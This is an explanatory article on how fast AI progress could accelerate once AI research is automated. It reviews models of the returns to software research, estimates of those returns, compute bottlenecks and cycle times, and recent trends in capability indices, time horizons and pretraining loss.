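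The *duplication exponent*, θ, describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If θ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Jones assumed that it is at most 1, because researchers repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If θ is 0.5, doubling the workforce makes progress only 41% faster. (Economists usually write this exponent as λ.)

The *difficulty exponent*, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

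g = δ R^θ A^(−β)

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. If β is 0, new ideas never get harder to find, and a fixed workforce can sustain exponential growth forever.

For g to stay constant, R^θ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. That means θ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A, or

growth of A = (θ/β) × growth of research input

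The ratio θ/β is r, the *returns to software research*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the research workforce doubles every year and software efficiency doubles every ten months, r is 1.2.

### When AI supplies the research effort

Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on those chips, so R is proportional to A. Putting this into Jones's law gives

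g = constant × A^(θ−β)

If θ is larger than β (equivalently, r is above 1), the growth rate rises as the technology improves. If r is exactly 1, it stays constant, and if r is below 1, growth fades.

In their paper for Forethought, a research organisation, Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

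The same thing happens in the continuous model. Each 1% rise in A raises the growth rate by (θ−β)%, and A itself grows at rate g, so

dg/dt = (θ−β) g²

It follows that 1/g falls by θ−β every year. If g₀ is the growth rate at the moment of full automation, 1/g starts at 1/g₀ and reaches zero after

t* = 1/(g₀(θ−β)) = 1/(g₀β(r−1))

At that moment the growth rate is infinite and a graph of A against time has a vertical asymptote, which is impossible in reality. Ord compares it to the singularities in physics, which show where a model must break down because something it leaves out has become dominant. t* therefore indicates how sharply progress accelerates while the model still holds, not the date of an actual event. The growth rate has doubled when half of t* has passed and is ten times its starting value when nine-tenths has.

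The table below applies these formulas with β set to 1 and is not a published forecast. It shows t* if software efficiency is tripling every year when full automation arrives (g₀ = ln 3, or about 1.1). It also shows how long efficiency takes to rise a thousandfold, from that starting pace and from a much faster one.

| r | Asymptote, starting from tripling yearly | Thousandfold gain, starting from tripling yearly | Thousandfold gain, starting from doubling monthly |
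|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | never | 13.6 years | 22 months |
| 1.0 | never | 6.3 years | 10 months |
| 1.07 | 13 years | 5.0 years | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 4.6 years | 3.4 years | 5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 3 months |

Each time in the asymptote column is a constant divided by r − 1, just as climate sensitivity S is a constant divided by λ, so when r is near 1, a small error in r causes a large error in the time. But the time to a thousandfold gain changes smoothly as r passes 1. If takeoff speed means the time between two levels, whether r is just above or just below 1 matters much less than the literature's focus on explosions suggests.

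The starting pace matters at least as much. Eth and Davidson suggest that full automation might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two, because automated researchers would far outnumber today's human ones. They add that the start could be slower, because the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computing for each second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

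Setting β to 1 is convenient, but with r at 1.5 it makes θ 1.5 as well, which breaks Jones's rule that θ is at most 1. If r stays at 1.5, lowering θ to 1 moves the asymptote from 1.8 years to 2.7 years, and lowering θ to 0.5 moves the asymptote to 5.5 years. Even a perfect measurement of r would therefore leave the speed uncertain by a factor of two or more.

The thousandfold gain is also in efficiency, so it means a thousand times as many automated researchers of the same intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent.

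### Estimates of r

Because r is a ratio of growth rates, researchers can estimate it while people still do most of the research. Eth and Davidson relied most on image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI compared this rate of improvement with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and got a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8–2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

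Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgment. Most of the data covered the compute needed to train a model and left out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and software tools that help a model carry out long tasks. They thought counting these might double r, and counting entirely new abilities might double it again. This gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4.

They lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical progress happened while computing power was growing, which allowed more experiments. Each new scale of model may also have made new easy improvements available, and with a fixed stock of chips, those would stop appearing. The adjustments are larger than the gap between the measured 1.4 and the threshold of 1, so the conclusion depends more on them than on the measurement.

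Tadepalli lists several later estimates. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r at 1.89 (range 1.07–3.21) for language models and 1.26 for image recognition. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in a paper the same year, used 1.2 (range 0.4–3.6), also from image recognition. Most of the central values are above 1, but three of them come from the history of image recognition, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

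Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, which gave a θ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from the recent doubling time of about 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. The average θ is well above Jones's limit of 1, which may mean that some of the progress attributed to researchers had other causes.

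Growing computing power is the most likely of those causes, and Chan and colleagues list it as a reason why r may be too high. Some software improvements work mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when computing power is plentiful but fairly small ones otherwise. Other errors could make r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting the people who published papers in each field, so their r is wrong if work in neighbouring fields also contributed and grew at a different rate.

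Outside AI, economists have tested Jones's law against growth rates of a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve rates many times higher and far more researchers working in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on parallel research could hold back the explosion that the standard model predicts. If some problems must be solved in sequence, adding a millionth researcher speeds up progress much less than the historical record implies.

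### How far an explosion could go

r cannot stay above 1 for ever. It has to fall to zero as software approaches the best that fixed chips can support. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human level. They expect the first fully automated researchers to need far more computing power for training than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

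Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate both the speed of an explosion and its size. They ran simulations with random values for the initial speed-up from automation, for r, and for the distance to the limits of software. They put the probability that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%. For more than ten years of progress in less than one, the figure was about 20%. (A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from chips and software together.)

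The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how, and by how much, efficiency might exceed the human brain's, then asked others to review the answers. In a later discussion, one of them accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulations assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20% figure, like the upper limit on climate sensitivity, is therefore less reliable than the middle of the distribution.

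### Computing power for experiments

In the simplest version of the model, research effort is only labour. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and in a software-only explosion the amount of computing power is fixed. Whether this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops research effort from growing. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs start equal in amount and importance, an unlimited number of researchers would only double total research effort.

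In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for Jones's law. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition applies, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. If it is below 1, progress accelerates without end only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as technology improves. They consider that implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

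Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how AI companies had responded to prices. A company that wants to keep costs down uses more of whatever has become cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how well one input replaces the other. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and fitted them in two ways.

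In one version, the input is computing power. The elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that researchers can easily substitute for computing power. In the other version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. As models grew, each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. The elasticity was then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot substitute for such experiments at all.

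Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, although the second version is meant to show how companies vary that number. The first version depends on how one prices computing power. A different pricing method lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, and so from above 1 to below it, though Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar.

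The disagreement is about whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. If they do, better software allows more useful experiments on the same chips. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If small experiments don't reveal what will work, better software doesn't allow more useful experiments, because it makes the best models and the experiments more powerful in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Even an elasticity near zero would rule out only endless acceleration, not a large speed-up from using the available experiments better.

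### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

Under Jones's law, enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks, including any improvement in quality.

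Sustaining an explosion requires both kinds of progress. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, however efficiently AI does the rest. Improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r. Both must be above 1 to sustain an explosion, and the lower one determines how sharply progress accelerates in the long run.

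For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the annual growth rate of software efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. These rates mean that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year and staff by about 2.4.

The capability return takes more steps because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts with METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year, and about 46% of that growth comes from software and not from larger training runs. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The formula is

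capability return = (k × s × growth of time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

Here k, which describes the spread of task lengths, is 1.31; s, the share from software, is 46%; and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is set at 0.61. The result is 3.45.

Tadepalli's simulations, 200,000 in all, varied all six inputs and gave these results.

| Return | Central calculation | Median of simulations | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
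|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both returns were above 1 in the 49% of simulations that produced an explosion. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. It therefore does little to confirm the similar estimate in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which gives a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration.

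The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

That uncertainty is probably larger than it is in the simulations. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth, which researchers measure in different and disputed ways. Three are close to 1 a year and the fourth is 0.09. The width of the combined distribution is an average of the margins of error within the studies and doesn't reflect the disagreement between them. As a result, the fourth estimate lies almost six standard deviations below the middle of the distribution. A random-effects analysis, which Marvel and Webb recommend for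 climate data, would give a much wider range.

The efficiency return is just as sensitive to the choice of research input. If computing power for experiments counts as an input alongside staff, total input grows at 1.15 a year and the return falls from 1.07 to 0.80. The estimate also combines staff data that begin in late 2022 with preferred efficiency data that cover only April 2024 to November 2025. Finally, the steady-state formula assumes that growth rates have stabilized. After a burst of hiring, efficiency growth takes time to catch up, and the ratio understates r until it does.

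The capability return exceeds 1 by a wider margin but is based on little data. Only 15 of the tasks used to estimate k took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52, which would reduce the capability return to about 1.4.

The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't be used to study the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu examined. It assumes that people always do some share of the tasks, which makes it unsuitable for a world in which AI research is fully automated. An AI that chooses research directions better than any person is represented only as more efficient, although this ability is central to other forecasts, including the AI Futures Model.

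### Feedback outside software

Holding chips constant makes the software loop easier to study, but it leaves out other loops that would probably run at the same time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

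A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress combined full automation of software research with automation of only 5% of work in other sectors. It reached a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate did not change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough. An r below 1 for software alone therefore does not rule out explosive growth. But the six years include the effects of better hardware and greater wealth, so they are not comparable with the times in the table for fixed chips.

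### The time taken by each cycle

Jones's law treats improvement as continuous, as if each advance immediately made researchers more productive. Real AI development happens in cycles, because a company must build each improvement into a system before that system can help find the next one. Ord calls the length of a cycle the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether an asymptote is possible.

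Ord starts with the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where the exponent r is 1 + θ − β, not the ratio θ/β. The exponent and the ratio are above 1 in the same cases, but they are different quantities. If θ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the exponent is 1.25 and the ratio is 2.

Because of this equation's form, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. If progress is instead proportional to A log A, A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every future date. This could happen if each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for example because they learn a little from one another.

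Asymptotes are much harder to reach when progress comes in cycles. If every cycle takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A remains finite however large the steps are. An asymptote requires cycles to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers work to double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so the infinite series is over in four years.

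Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles could become arbitrarily short. Designing new chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up while cycles shorten and then settle into a new, much faster exponential. Growth would slow only when AI approached some limit on its abilities.

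An explosion is therefore hard to detect early, because whether growth leads to an asymptote depends on what happens at every level of technology, including levels far beyond any yet observed. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% may look like the start of an explosion, but if they keep rising by 10 points a month, A stays finite forever. Measured returns above 1 are thus only limited evidence of an asymptote, even if the measurements are accurate. The time between two particular levels is easier to estimate, since it depends only on the speed of progress between them.

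Researchers have argued most about the training cycle. Eth and Davidson think long training runs would "delay" an explosion but not "prevent" it. A company could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If training takes two months and efficiency improves 30-fold, the next model could use ten times as much effective compute and train in a third of the time. If this could continue indefinitely, the runs would take 60 days, 20 days, about 7 days and so on, for a total of three months.

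Ord replies that training time would reach some minimum, after which progress would stop approaching an asymptote. Both arguments can be right. If the minimum were one week and each new model still received ten times as much effective training as the last, progress would be exponential, as Ord expects, but tenfold every week. Takeoff speed therefore depends more on how long the minimum is than on whether there is one. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far companies could avoid full training runs by improving existing models.

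A minimum cycle time could still set a firm lower bound on the length of takeoff, which estimates of r cannot. To use invented numbers, if getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence took at least five successive cycles of at least a month each, takeoff would last at least five months whatever the value of r. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

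## Trends in compute, efficiency and measured capability

Climate scientists have estimated climate sensitivity by comparing the warming since the nineteenth century with the forcing that caused it. The record of AI progress allows a similar comparison between measured capability and the inputs that produced it, mainly computing power and research. Uncertainty about aerosols made past forcing hard to estimate, and uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency similarly makes it hard to tell how much of AI's progress came from better software. Most of the record also dates from before AI did much AI research, so it is better evidence about takeoff's initial speed than about how that speed would change.

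### Scaling laws

Developers first *pretrain* a language model by teaching it to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model's *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for loss.

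In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size. If developers enlarge the model and its training data together, a common form of the law is

L = E + k C^(−a)

Here C is the compute used in training, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. If a is 0.15, which is close to published estimates, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above E.

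The law links an input to a score and doesn't mention time. To get a speed from it, one has to add an assumption about how fast compute grows:

speed at which loss falls = a × (L − E) × growth rate of C

If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year, because L − E shrinks. Speeding up this decline requires compute to grow faster than before, or better algorithms and data that get more out of it. Researchers often multiply actual compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the result *effective compute*.

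Models' usefulness can keep growing just as fast when their loss falls more slowly, because a small drop in loss may separate a model that can prove a theorem from one that can't. The scaling law doesn't predict where such thresholds lie.

### Growth in computing power and spending

The computing power used in the largest training runs has historically grown by a factor of three to four a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the usual fall in the price of compute at about 30% a year. Together these figures imply that spending on a leading training run grew by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8 a year. At a factor of 2.5, the cost of a $1 billion run would reach $100 billion in five years and nearly $10 trillion in ten. Spending can't keep growing like that for much longer, so at some point growth in training compute will contribute less to progress, even if AI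 research goes well.

For now, revenue is growing fast enough to pay for expansion. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from combining two companies with different growth rates. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so the combined rate moves towards ten as Anthropic's share of the total rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

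Todd also reports that the price of compute rose by 30% over four months in early 2026, the first sharp increase. This could reflect a temporary rush for AI coding tools, or it could be the start of a longer rise as AI workers make each chip more valuable.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed result. Researchers have measured it in at least three ways, and their estimates differ by about a factor of ten.

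One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to fit a statistical model to the historical record. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this using the dates, training compute and log-perplexity of 231 language models, and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Newer models are usually also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale.

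Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the gains from better training data and better model recipes. They took one published recipe and one public collection of training text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year.

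The third approach tracks the least compute any model has needed to match a benchmark score that earlier models reached. In one middle range of scores, this gives an efficiency improvement of 16 to 26 times per year. Matching a score is probably easier than reaching it first, because later developers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

The choice of method matters a great deal for the feedback models, which calculate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The last column below divides each efficiency estimate by 0.86, the growth rate of research staff that Tadepalli used. The results are only illustrative, because the efficiency and staff figures cover different years.

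| Method | Efficiency gain per year | Growth rate | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining small models (Patel and Han) | 1.9 times | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Statistical fit to 231 models (Epoch AI) | 2.8 times | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| Matching an earlier benchmark score | 16 to 26 times | 2.8 to 3.3 | 3.2 to 3.8 |

With the same staff data, then, software progress fades, accelerates slowly or explodes, depending on what one means by efficiency.

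Part of the disagreement comes from treating efficiency as a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to see how much each contributed, and found that together these explained a factor of less than 10. Innovations that only other researchers had measured added another factor of less than 10.

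Most of the missing gain depended on scale. In training runs at several sizes, the newer transformer's loss fell faster than the older LSTM's as compute increased, so the transformer's advantage kept growing. Allowing for this raised the total explained gain to 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. For someone training only small models, the gain over the same eleven years was less than 100 times, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

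These results support Chan and colleagues' warning that estimates of r may be too high because computing power was growing at the time. Patel and Han point to an opposite effect of size. Careful data selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, and it may matter less for the largest ones. Their small-scale factor of 12 could be too high for a leading company's models, while their factor of 3.7 for recipes could be too low.

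They also leave open whether data can remain the main source of improvement. The internet isn't growing fast enough to supply much more text, and they did not test how well AI-written text can replace it. However, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested that automated researchers would be good at improving training data, since they could train small models on different data and compare their performance.

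### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A benchmark of model capability is useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model scores higher if it does well on benchmarks where other models do poorly. The scale is arbitrary, like that of an IQ test. Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

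Epoch AI analyzed models released up to the end of 2025 and found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, 90% faster than the 8 points a year before that. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, from October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully in April. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models (which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer) and all other models. The other five steepened continuously. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as the simplest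 feedback model does when r is above 1.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, used it to predict later ones, and repeated the process with one more observation each time. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether more frequent releases could make progress look faster than it was, and whether removing a single model would change the ranking.

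Three of the four measures accelerated compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted those three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not trained for. The other three measures are mostly mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in both, so they are well suited to *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to check, which could include choosing research directions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test for acceleration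 could easily have missed a change.

The study gives stronger evidence that progress sped up than it does about the shape of the curve. On individual measures, several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines. Over six months, a straight line and a gently steepening curve give nearly the same forecast, but the difference between them matters most for takeoff.

In a September 2026 update to the ECI result, Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning one, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

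Since then the reasoning line has been close to straight. Claude Fable 5 set the highest score, 162.5, in June 2026, and no model had passed it by the end of August, when the line had reached about 165. That shortfall is within the normal scatter, but it counts against a strong feedback loop having already started. If the pace had started at 14 points a year in September 2024 and doubled every year, the index would have gained about 47 points by June 2026, but it gained only about 25.

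### Time horizons

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Most of the tasks behind that estimate took people eight hours or less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that rapid progress made longer tasks necessary. Time Horizon 1.1, the version that added them, gave a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for 2025 alone, though the 2025 figure depends on only a few models.

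According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of 14 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.6 doublings longer. AI would reach month-long tasks in about April 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, and almost a year later, in about March 2028, if it doubled every seven months.

METR's tasks are also becoming too short to measure the newest models. Todd estimated from results on other benchmarks that Claude Mythos, released two months after Opus 4.6, would have a horizon of about 40 hours, but METR's longest task took 30. A model that succeeds at nearly every task could have almost any horizon above that, so the estimate becomes very uncertain just when an acceleration would be most interesting. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its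 full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Evidence that horizons are growing faster is weaker if it appears at only one success rate. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend, but its 80% horizon, about one hour, was on the trend or slightly below it.

Many people expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. They argue that an AI able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks could do the same over several months. If they are right, this would happen even if research inside AI companies continued at a constant pace, because each extra skill would add more hours than the last. A reader of Todd's article replied that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who completes multiweek tasks well is still not ready to lead a project with a million lines of code.

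### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The strongest claim of a recent acceleration is based on loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most of AI's abilities come from training better predictors, and that companies should therefore compare their models' losses and base shared safety standards on them. As a first step, Pachocki published OpenAI's record for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was kept out of training.

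GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models had losses below 0.8, and OpenAI said that one with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. The Swedish technology news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now gives a range of four to ten.

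Under the scaling law, for loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must grow at least seven times as fast on a log scale. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow at least 16,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.5 times a year, the minimum would be about 17-fold. How plausible the speedup is therefore depends heavily on whether growth in the slow period was normal.

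Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from reasoning and later stages of training. Loss had fallen by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year at most, and the rate since February is no more than twice that. The sevenfold figure therefore compares recent progress mainly with a long period in which loss hardly changed.

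gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for both. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having solved its pretraining problems, the company could apply all of that research together and use computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for one or more larger training runs, which usually last three to four months. gw considers this the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for not including it.

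If gw is right, the fast rate will end when OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips. The timing is consistent with AI research assistants having contributed, but the curve can be explained without them.

Measurement problems could also exaggerate the break. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and a better model could have the same loss as an older one. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, and it may not have, the slow period would look slower than it was. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement.

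A second company's data would help to decide between these explanations. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, released Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had never stopped falling. gw's explanation would predict a smaller break at the company without a pause. However, the two companies used different test data, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

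### Why loss and capability disagree

If models' capability improved in proportion to their prediction, the ECI should also have started rising faster in early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found no such acceleration in the ECI or in METR's own capability index.

Pretraining loss leaves out a large part of training because, as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap represents about a year and a half of progress.

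Ivanov estimated this effect for reasoning models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with equal pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best downloadable reasoning models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than lower pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share applies to the leading companies' private models.

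This explains how capability can rise while loss stays flat, as it did at OpenAI until 2026. It is less useful for explaining how loss can fall quickly while capability keeps to its old trend. Three METR researchers offered a hypothesis for that case in a research note on 5 December, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Models also differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason, and the balance between this skill and pretraining has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Benchmarks allow long answers, so scores depend on both. Progress in pretraining could then have replaced progress in reasoning as the main source of improvement, leaving the total pace about the same.

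Capability measures should count for more than loss in estimating takeoff speed, because research depends on what the finished system can do, and lowering loss is only one way to improve that. Loss may still give early warning if companies take some time to turn a better pretrained model into a more capable product.

### What a bend in the trend can reveal

A new training method, a rise in spending and a feedback loop can all speed up progress, and telling them apart requires knowing how progress continues afterward.

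Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for the cause of the 2024 acceleration. As long as it used only a small part of the computing budget, companies could scale it up much faster than pretraining. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that this growth would slow once the two used similar amounts of compute. Progress would then return to its old rate, with a lasting gain of less than a year. The ECI had not returned to its old slope by mid-2026, almost two years after the first reasoning models, so if the boost is temporary, it has lasted longer than one would expect from that argument.

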